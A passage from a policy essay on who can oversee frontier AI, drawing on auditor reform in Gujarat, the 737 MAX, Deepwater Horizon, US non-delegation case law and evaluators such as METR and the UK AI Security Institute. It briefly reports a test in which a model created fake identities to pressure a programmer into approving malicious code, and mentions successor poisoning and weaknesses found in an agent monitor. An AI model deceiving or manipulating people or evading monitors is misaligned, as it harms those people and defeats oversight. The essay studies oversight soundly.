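gulzar05 (2015), a blogger on Indian public policy, makes a different objection: the old system was so obviously bad that beating it proved little. Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market where the audited party didn't hire the auditor, but the blogger replies that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works, such as school buildings. The criticism is fair as far as the size of the effect is concerned. An auditor with a valuable reputation and a watchful regulator will probably lie less than Gujarat's auditors did,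 which leaves less for a reform to correct. But the old system wasn't a straw man, since it had licences, limits on workload and compulsory rotation, and reformers often recommend the same safeguards elsewhere.

Random assignment can also give a company an auditor who doesn't know its business, a drawback the trial hardly measured. A pollution auditor can take readings at an unfamiliar factory, but a financial auditor may need months to understand a company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. An auditor can stay independent during a long assignment as long as the company can't end it.

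In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now matches auditors with factories, which pay a fixed fee for the audit. The state's guidelines also require a second check of auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. So an industry can fund its own audits without choosing its auditors or negotiating their fees, though the trial didn't test that exact arrangement because it paid auditors from research funds.

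India followed in August 2025 with national rules that also assign projects to auditors at random. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises this provision for leaving auditors with little authority, and suggests treating an audit as valid unless someone shows an error or a conflict of interest. It also objects that the rules don't require anyone to publish the audits. That seems the more serious complaint, because an official who overrules an honest auditor is much easier to catch if outsiders can read both reports.

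### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out certification work on its behalf, under a programme that Congress required, called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing, for example, pays the employees who decide whether many parts of its designs meet federal rules. The FAA sets the rules, supervises the employees, and can take the work back.

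The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In its final report (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

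The FAA can't examine every part of an airliner equally closely, so it concentrates on those that are new or dangerous, and it needs the manufacturer to identify them. According to the committee's findings, as Good Morning America reported them, Boeing didn't classify MCAS as critical to safety and played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers hadn't known. By handing over much of the testing, the FAA also lost much of the knowledge it needed to decide what to test itself.

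The 737 MAX complied with the rules but crashed twice within five months, which the committee called "clear evidence that the current regulatory system is fundamentally flawed". An expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary disagreed. It warned that radical changes could damage the collaboration behind aviation's remarkable safety record, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*.

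These positions can be reconciled. Flying became extremely safe while manufacturers were doing much of the certification, so delegation isn't inherently disastrous. But that record doesn't show that an agency can delegate safely when it no longer understands what it has delegated. The inspector general's 2021 report also put the blame there, as its title indicates: *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*.

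In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened it, requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and giving the FAA approval over the individual employees who act for it. The FAA also took back a separate task, the final check that each finished plane is fit to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022 after problems with production quality. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 planes a month.

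The FAA has since returned the final checks to Boeing in stages. From September 2025, the two did the checks in alternate weeks. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA announced in July 2026 that the two were reaching similar findings, and that Boeing could certify all its 737 MAX and 787 planes from the following week. By then the production limit had risen to 47 a month. The FAA said its inspectors would spend more time looking for defects earlier in manufacturing. In November, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from a new 737 production line, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*.

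Taking turns, like Gujarat's back-checks, lets a public body compare a firm's findings with its own before trusting them. It is a weaker test, though, because Boeing knew whose week it was and had good reason to be careful while it was trying to regain its authority. The final check also covers only whether a particular plane is in good order and matches the approved design, which included MCAS. The July 2026 decision is therefore little evidence of whether the FAA would notice a similar mistake today.

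### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

Public inspectors can fail as badly as private ones. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, policed the safety of the drilling. It also leased seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue.

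The agency's job of raising revenue conflicted with its job of enforcing safety. Leasing and royalties brought in billions of dollars a year, which politicians of both parties welcomed, while a strict safety inspection raised no money and could delay a well. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded in 2011 that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety. Although oil companies did not hire the agency, it had a financial reason to keep them drilling, much as an auditor has a reason to keep a client.

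The agency was also short of expertise. Its budget and training didn't keep up as companies moved into deeper and more dangerous water, and it had only a few dozen inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. The government couldn't match the salaries that oil companies offered engineers. Some inspectors were also too close to the industry. The Interior Department's inspector general found that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there, and had reported no violations.

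For many technical rules, the agency relied on engineering standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for the oil industry. The commission thought these standards had sunk to a level that almost every company could already meet. State governments adopt the private boiler code in much the same way, but an engineering society writes that code, not a lobby, and boilers were changing more slowly than deepwater wells.

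Before leaving a well, a crew can lower the pressure inside it to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon did this test on the day of the explosion and misread the result. Federal rules neither required the test nor explained how to interpret it.

The agency had also considered making companies plan for their own risks, an approach Coglianese and Lazer recommend for industries whose results are hard to measure. It proposed such a rule in 1991. The industry asked for a voluntary standard instead, the American Petroleum Institute wrote one, and the agency still hadn't made the planning compulsory when the well blew out almost twenty years later. That looks very much like self-regulation preventing a law, although the agency's own lack of urgency must have contributed. The agency issued the rule in October 2010.

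The Interior Department split the agency into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue in 2010 and 2011. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest but did not by itself add engineers. The commission also wanted the oil industry to set up a safety institute similar to INPO. That is difficult because oil companies compete with each other and guard their drilling technology, whereas American nuclear plants in 1979 mostly belonged to local monopolies that had little to lose by sharing what they knew.

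### How well the evidence supports each condition

The strongest evidence is for taking the choice of auditor away from the firm. It comes from a randomised trial that measured the effects on both false reporting and actual pollution, though the trial covered only one kind of audit in one Indian state. Offshore drilling shows that putting inspectors on the public payroll does not guarantee their independence, because they can still depend on the industry's goodwill for their agency's revenue or their next job.

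Shared exposure has much weaker support. Nuclear companies plausibly policed each other because one accident would hurt them all, but chemical companies also shared a reputation, and their programme didn't make members improve faster. Shared exposure is therefore not enough to make self-regulation work. King and Lenox hypothesise that self-regulation also needs sanctions from informed outsiders. The nuclear and chemical industries differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of the NRC.

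Evidence from Gujarat gives some support to re-checking private inspections, which is easy to add to almost any arrangement. An agency that can't afford to inspect every firm may be able to repeat a fifth of the private inspections, as long as nobody knows in advance which ones. But it needs competent people to do this, and it has to punish the violations they find, since the plants in Gujarat that had little to fear from the board didn't clean up.

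The evidence that public expertise matters comes only from individual cases. The FAA and the Minerals Management Service both failed to understand new technology they were supposed to oversee, and it is hard to see how either could have supervised it well without understanding it. But investigators study agencies closely after a disaster and seldom hold hearings on equally understaffed agencies whose industries have been lucky. Nobody knows how many such agencies there are, so we can't tell from these two failures how much a given shortage of engineers raises the risk of an accident.

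## Which powers can a private regulator lawfully hold?

American constitutional law can bar a private body from a task even when it is the best candidate. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, executive power to the President and judicial power to the federal courts. None of them may hand that power to a private organisation, but they may accept its help. Courts use the private non-delegation doctrine to distinguish lawful help from an unlawful transfer of power.

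The doctrine doesn't affect private governance that relies on persuasion or on customers. Underwriters Laboratories doesn't need permission to withhold its mark from a toaster, because the manufacturer can still sell the toaster without the mark. The legal problem starts when a federal law makes a private decision binding on people who never agreed to it.

### The coal cases

In 1935 Congress tried to stabilise the coal industry, where mines were undercutting each other's prices and wages. Its law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half the miners agree on maximum working hours that would bind every mine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave some companies power over their competitors.

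Congress tried again and put a public body in charge. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal agency, the National Bituminous Coal Commission, could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, a Supreme Court filing for the US government, stress that the boards worked under the agency's "authority and surveillance" and that the agency set the final prices. The producers were presumably as self-interested as those of 1936, and they knew more about coal than the commissioners did, but the commissioners could now overrule them.

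Courts still allow a private body to propose, advise and assist, as long as it stays subordinate to a public body that can approve, reject or change what it does.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered the role of a private non-profit company that helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a subsidy programme for phone and internet services. The Court found the company "broadly subordinate" to the FCC because it has to follow the FCC's rules, the FCC makes the final decisions, and anyone with a grievance against the company can ask the FCC to consider the matter afresh. An agency apparently doesn't have to approve a private body's every step in advance. But the company mostly administers payments, so the case is a weak guide to private bodies that search property or fine people.

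### How the SEC took charge of self-regulation

The law on subordination matters a great deal to FINRA, which grew out of the light supervision that Congress chose for stock exchanges in 1934. The exchanges regulated themselves, and the SEC held its power to intervene in reserve. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became FINRA.

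*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026), a Cato Institute essay, describes how the SEC gained more control over self-regulators after experience showed that they were missing things. The 1975 reforms widened the SEC's review of their decisions and gave it more power to change their rules, issue its own and enforce the law directly. The SEC also used informal pressure. Legal scholars call this the federalization of self-regulation. FINRA still does much of the daily work and has much of the expertise, but the SEC increasingly decides what the rules are.

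Frazier accepts that some of this was justified. A self-regulatory organisation can fine and expel its members, and a stockbroker can hardly do business outside FINRA. Each failure also gives Congress a reason to add supervision, which it seldom removes when things go well. But the exchanges had about forty years under the lighter arrangement, and Frazier doesn't compare their record with what a conventional agency would have achieved. A legislature that needs a working regulator quickly might reasonably start with a private one and expect to tighten control later.

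A further restriction came in November 2024, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered FINRA not to put any expulsion into effect until the SEC had reviewed it, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). FINRA was using an expedited process to try to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities, which argued that FINRA was either a private body with too little government oversight or a government body whose officials nobody had properly appointed. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that expulsion is different from other penalties because the firm has to close its trading business at once, and a later SEC decision can't bring that business back.

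The order is a narrow, preliminary ruling by a divided panel, and Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) points out that the judges didn't decide Alpine's main constitutional arguments. FINRA can still investigate and fine its members. But a private AI regulator would want the power to keep a dangerous developer out of the market, which is close to the power the court restrained.

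### The horseracing cases

Each state regulated its own horse races until 2020, when Congress copied the securities model to deal with doping and unsafe racetracks. It authorised a private non-profit company, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Five of the company's nine board members come from outside the industry.

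The copy omitted the SEC's power to rewrite a self-regulatory organisation's rules. The FTC could only check that the Horseracing Authority's rules were consistent with the Act. When members of the public objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the policy. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that this made the private body superior to the public one. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, in words borrowed from securities law. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have accepted it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

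Courts disagree about enforcement. Under the Act, the Horseracing Authority and its contractor can investigate a trainer, search a barn, bring a charge and impose a fine without asking the FTC. Only afterwards can an administrative judge and then the FTC's commissioners reconsider the penalty from scratch. In June, Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that this later review isn't enough, because the investigation and the search are themselves enforcement.

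In one of the opinion's examples, three private investigators visited a woman at home about an alleged doping violation. By her account, they questioned her coercively in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Horseracing Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for 48 months, and she later settled. Although the FTC could have cancelled a fine like that, it couldn't have undone the search.

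The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025, holding that the FTC keeps ultimate control because it can write the rules for investigations and reconsider every penalty. Sauer and colleagues defend this view using the example of the rule that limits how often a jockey may strike a horse. The Horseracing Authority counts the strikes on a video of the race, and the FTC can watch the same video and count again. Sauer and colleagues add that in December 2025 the FTC approved a rule requiring the Horseracing Authority to get FTC permission before it issues a subpoena or files a civil enforcement suit.

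The courts differ mainly over whether potential control is enough. The Sixth Circuit gives weight to the FTC's ability to restrain the Horseracing Authority, while the Fifth Circuit looks for control in the Act itself. The permission rule therefore helps the government's case only partly, since a later FTC could repeal it. The jockey example is convincing for violations that leave a complete record, and an AI evaluator that saved every test could give an agency a similar record to review. An inspector who has read a developer's trade secrets is more like the investigators in the barn, because a later ruling cannot undo the disclosure.

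The Supreme Court has not yet settled the disagreement. In August 2026 both the government and the Horseracing Authority asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, which is on hold in the meantime. A similar case has gone back to the Eighth Circuit, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court asked to rule on whether Congress can delegate government power*, a page by lawyers for the challengers.

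Another challenge, under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, could be more disruptive. The clause sets out how federal officers must be appointed, and Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas racing company, argues that it covers the Horseracing Authority's directors. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because Supreme Court precedent led it to treat the Horseracing Authority as private. Gulf Coast has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the website Supreme Court Report put the chance that it will at 28%, about seven times the usual rate. In *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, Berry (2026) agrees with the company that directors who hold government power need the same kind of appointment as federal officers. If the Court agreed, Congress could still use such a body, but the body would lose much of what made it private.

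| Private body | What it could do | Public control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal producers (1936) | Set working hours for competitors | Their agreement was binding without approval | Struck down |
| Coal boards (1940) | Propose minimum prices | An agency could approve, reject or change them | Upheld |
| FCC's administrator (2025) | Help run a subsidy programme | The FCC makes the rules and final decisions | Upheld |
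| FINRA (2024) | Expel a firm immediately | The SEC could review the expulsion afterwards | Probably unlawful |
| Horseracing Authority, rulemaking | Propose national rules | The FTC approves them and can rewrite them | Upheld by three appeals courts |
| Horseracing Authority, enforcement | Investigate, search and fine | The FTC can review penalties afterwards | Appeals courts disagree |

A private AI regulator could therefore draft standards and run tests without much legal risk. It probably couldn't shut a developer out of the market before an agency had reviewed the decision. Whether it could lawfully search offices or impose fines might depend on which court heard the case.

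### The loss of speed

People who want a FINRA for AI hope that a private body could revise its tests almost as fast as developers release models. Frazier's main objection is that the law removes much of this advantage. If a private certificate determines whether a company may release a model, the certifier needs close public supervision. This supervision brings approvals, appeals and delays. With looser supervision, the body could act faster, but it might be unlawful and would be less accountable to the public.

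Under the horseracing timetable, the FTC publishes each proposed rule for comment and then has 60 days to decide on it. Suppose an AI evaluator under the same system finds a flaw in its hacking test on 1 March, takes two weeks to correct it, and waits another two weeks for the agency to publish the correction. The new test might not take effect until the end of May. A developer that released a model every six weeks could release two in that time, both checked with the flawed test.

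Frazier proposes dividing the work among specialised private bodies, which would develop tests and evaluate models. Each body would answer to an existing agency. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could supervise the evaluators of hacking risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services could supervise those of biological risks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing (renamed CAISSI that autumn), would decide which models count as frontier models and set the minimum evaluation that every body must carry out. It would also keep the agencies informed about new capabilities.

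Decisions with higher stakes would require more procedure. The private bodies could update technical standards continuously, and a model with a minor fault could get a provisional certificate and a deadline for fixing it. Decisions to force disclosure, punish a developer, suspend a model or exclude a company would stay with a federal agency, or take effect only after a prompt, independent agency review. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews and send appeals against exclusion to a particular federal court. It would also decide whether a developer could deploy a model with interim safeguards during an appeal.

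This plan fits the case law well because it keeps private bodies in the advisory role that the Supreme Court accepted in 1940 and 2025, and requires the review the D.C. Circuit wanted before an expulsion. Williamson's argument about probity also supports leaving the most sensitive decisions to the government.

However, the plan probably saves less time than it seems to. A private evaluator can change a test overnight if the result is only advice. But if an agency suspends every model that fails, the test works like a binding rule, and a developer could argue that the agency must approve any change to it. The agency can avoid this by judging each result itself, but then it needs staff who understand the tests. So the plan is fast only if the agency is competent, and a shortage of public competence was one reason for using private bodies.

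In June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down most of the limits protecting the independence of regulatory agencies, according to Totenberg (2026) in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*. A president who favours one developer, or has a grudge against another, may now find it easier to influence the officials who decide whether to suspend a model. This makes the court review in Frazier's plan more important, though it doesn't make private coercion lawful.

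### Would developers choose the easiest evaluator?

Frazier concedes that his plan could lead to forum shopping, in which a developer seeks oversight from the evaluator or agency it expects to be most lenient. He thinks a common federal minimum, cross-checks between evaluators, and published performance figures would help. How well these would work depends on what the developer can choose.

Choosing between agencies is less of a problem for the most capable models. A frontier model can write computer code and answer questions about viruses, so it would presumably need evaluations in both fields, even if one of them was lenient. Narrower models are harder to classify. Frazier sensibly wants to exempt single-application models from irrelevant standards, but this gives developers a reason to describe their models narrowly. A company might present a system that designs proteins as ordinary laboratory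 software. Someone would have to check what the system can do before deciding which evaluation it needs, and Frazier's plan doesn't clearly give anyone that job.

Choosing between evaluators in the same field is the more serious danger. Frazier wants evaluators to compete but doesn't specify who would select and pay them. Gujarat's auditors all worked to the same legal limits, but those hired by the factories still hid most violations of the limits on boiler smoke. A federal minimum for AI evaluations would have the same weakness if an evaluator could meet it with a careless search for dangerous behaviour.

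The agency could remove most of this temptation by assigning and paying evaluators, as the Gujarat trial did. Evaluators could still compete if the agency gave better pay or more work to those that missed the least, and Frazier's cross-checks would help identify them. But developers would lose their choice of evaluator, and it is harder to repeat a test on an AI model than on a chimney. If two good evaluators find different dangers in the same model, the agency has to decide whether the difference is due to carelessness or luck.

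### Do the existing agencies know enough?

Frazier says that sector-specific agencies already have relevant expertise, so they could supervise private evaluators better than a new AI regulator could. He doesn't give evidence for this, and earlier in the essay he writes that existing government institutions are "poorly equipped to evaluate" the risks of frontier AI.

Both statements can be true if they refer to different skills. A health official may know which steps in making a pathogen are hard, and so which answers from a model would be dangerous. Getting the model to demonstrate everything it can do is a separate skill, and an official without it may not notice that an evaluator asked the wrong questions. The FAA knew a great deal about aircraft but had a similar gap when it approved the 737 MAX.

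Dividing supervision among agencies could make this shortage worse. Suppose the government can hire 30 people who know how to test frontier models. A single regulator could employ all of them, while five agencies would get six each. An agency would then lose a third of its team if two people resigned. Regular briefings from CAISI would help, but much less than having a colleague who can examine a particular test and spot what is missing.

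Some dangers also don't belong to any sector. Frazier lists loss of control among the real risks of frontier AI, but a model that resists its developer's instructions isn't obviously a matter for the health department or the cybersecurity agency. He leaves CAISI a few questions that cut across sectors, mainly where to set the thresholds and the minimum evaluation. If CAISI also supervised evaluations of loss of control, it would come to resemble the central regulator he wanted to avoid, though it couldn't punish anyone. That might still be better than leaving the risk unsupervised.

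### The European limit

European Union law applies a different test, based on how much discretion is delegated. In *Meroni* (1958), the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had left bodies set up under Belgian private law to run a scheme for managing the price of scrap metal. The European Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use it could check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion to make policy.

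EU lawyers later applied the same limit to the Union's own public agencies. The United Kingdom challenged the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall). In 2014 the Court relaxed the limit somewhat, upholding the power because EU law set detailed conditions for using it and courts could review each decision.

The American test allows a private body to use considerable judgement if an agency can overrule it. *Meroni* also limits how much judgement an EU institution can delegate. An EU institution could more safely ask a private laboratory to check whether a model exceeds a fixed score than to decide how much risk Europeans should accept. Checks against a fixed limit are easier to arrange for boilers, which have an agreed maximum pressure, than for frontier models, for which many thresholds don't exist yet.

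## Who has the skill, access and independence to oversee frontier AI today?

American law would let a private laboratory test frontier models as long as a public agency could overrule it. This requires a laboratory able to run the tests and an agency that knows enough to overrule it. In late 2026 the candidates are the developers, private evaluators such as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a few government bodies, and the accounting firms, insurers and standards bodies that check other industries. The table gives a rough comparison.

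| Institution | Skill | Access to models and records | Resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The most | Complete | The most | The least |
| METR and similar evaluators | High, but in few people | Deep at some companies, with their permission | Small | Nothing to sell, but close to the developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Runs its own tests of frontier models | Tests developers' models | About eight times the US centre's budget | Separate from developers, but part of a government |
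| EU AI Office | Gets some technical help from outside | Has the AI Act behind it | Part of the European Commission | Separate from developers, but part of the Commission |
| CAISSI (United States) | Has lost staff | What developers agree to share | $10 million a year | Reports informally to the White House |
| Accounting firms, insurers, standards bodies | Good with records, new to model behaviour | By contract | Large in total | Strict rules for accountants, but clients pay |

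### Developers

Developers know the most about frontier models because they build them and use them first. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that by the time outsiders study a new model, it may already be helping to build its successor.

A company with complete access can still assess itself badly. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about using the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including the results of its own tests. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its original report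 gave readers poor grounds for believing it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, is the best example of what a private evaluator can do. The work lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, the use of AI and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

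METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

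*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that most of the METR team, relying partly on evidence METR couldn't publish, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. A factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

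Outside access was useful here partly because insiders had such a poor sense of the answer. In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee who finishes ten experiments in a day may still learn nothing from them or have to wait for a training run.

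Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential details that could speed up other developers. That reason may well be sincere, since faster competitors would be a safety problem as well as a commercial one, but only Anthropic and METR have seen enough to judge whether each redaction was necessary. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but they can't check METR's reading of it.

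METR also used its access to dispute what Anthropic had told the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. In a confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". People who had read only the public version would have had no reason to object, since 1.97 is less than 2.

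In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. The two disagreed over Anthropic's early-warning threshold, because METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

### What private evaluators depend on

Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily, and the terms have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it made no redactions. It announced better terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), soon after it and other companies promised in a White House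 accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

An evaluator needs this kind of access because testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, gives the example in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor while only the company's own staff are using it. Other risks depend on whether the company monitors its models properly and how it reacts to a warning, which nobody can find out by testing the model alone.

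But a company that grants access can also limit it. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but that METR hasn't verified this; an inspector with a legal right to return could have done so.

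METR avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. It accepted only free tokens (units of model use), which it spent mostly on data analysis. METR discloses on its website that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all supplied it with access and tokens.

Deep access also makes a small organisation worth attacking. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 thieves stole one of its keys for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A developer could cite such risks as a legitimate reason for refusing to share something, or as an excuse.

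Some critics think METR couldn't restrain Anthropic even with perfect security. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that hosts some of those employees. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work.

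Moving evaluators into the company's offices may further weaken their independence. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo fears that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. But he also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because even a million documents can be useless to them. Evaluators would probably struggle to get that access without risking their independence.

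METR's reviews of the February and August reports show that its ties to Anthropic don't prevent it from criticising the company publicly, though nobody can tell whether it would have been harsher without them. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can remove the people who oversee it.

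### Public bodies

The United States has the leading developers, but its public evaluator, CAISI, is very small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November. CAISI has also lost staff. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since.

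CAISSI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October the news website The Information had reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

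Some people think being closer to the president could help the centre by bringing it more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. The White House says it wants to ensure continued American leadership in AI, which gives it a reason to dislike bad news about an American model, much as the Minerals Management Service had a reason to keep oil companies drilling. This doesn't prove that anybody has changed a finding, but outsiders have little evidence either way because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Congress began asking why in August. METR at least published its conclusions and described what was missing.

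The UK AI Security Institute is in a much better position than CAISSI. Its budget is about $80 million a year, eight times CAISSI's, and it runs its own tests of demanding behaviour. In one test, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The Institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. The incident suggests that public evaluators can run tests realistic enough to reveal alarming behaviour, but that even skilled evaluators can fail to keep those tests away from outsiders.

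The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act but gets some of its technical help from METR. Outside help is sensible for a new regulator, provided its own staff could tell if the advice was wrong. METR also works with the UK institute and belongs to a consortium organised by CAISI's parent institute. If the same few experts advise several governments and also evaluate the developers, the institutions' judgments of a model may not be independent, and a mistake in the experts' methods could pass every check.

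### Accounting firms, insurers and standards bodies

Accounting firms are good at tracing figures back to records and checking whether a company follows its own procedures. They could probably do the check that Anthropic dropped, because dividing computing power among projects is much like dividing costs among departments, but they would need help deciding what counts as safety work. They also have stricter independence rules than AI evaluators. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have a conflict of interest.

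Established firms have started to evaluate frontier AI. Anthropic has engaged Accenture, a large consulting company, to evaluate its models, along with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. But experience with company records is of limited use in judging whether a model would deceive its operators. Conventional audits can also achieve little. In 2021 New York City required employers to have their AI hiring tools audited, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites research suggesting that the law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

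Insurers are good at inspecting boilers partly because they have paid claims on many that burst and know what went wrong. They have no comparable record of catastrophes from frontier models, so any premium would be largely a guess. Engineers could write a boiler code once they knew how to build a safe boiler, but a standards body would struggle to write one for very capable models because developers and evaluators don't yet agree on how to keep control of them.

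### What money and law could fix quickly

Some of these gaps look easy to close. The US government could match the British budget for about $70 million a year, and it could appoint a permanent director for CAISI almost immediately. Congress could require the centre to publish its findings, except for dangerous details.

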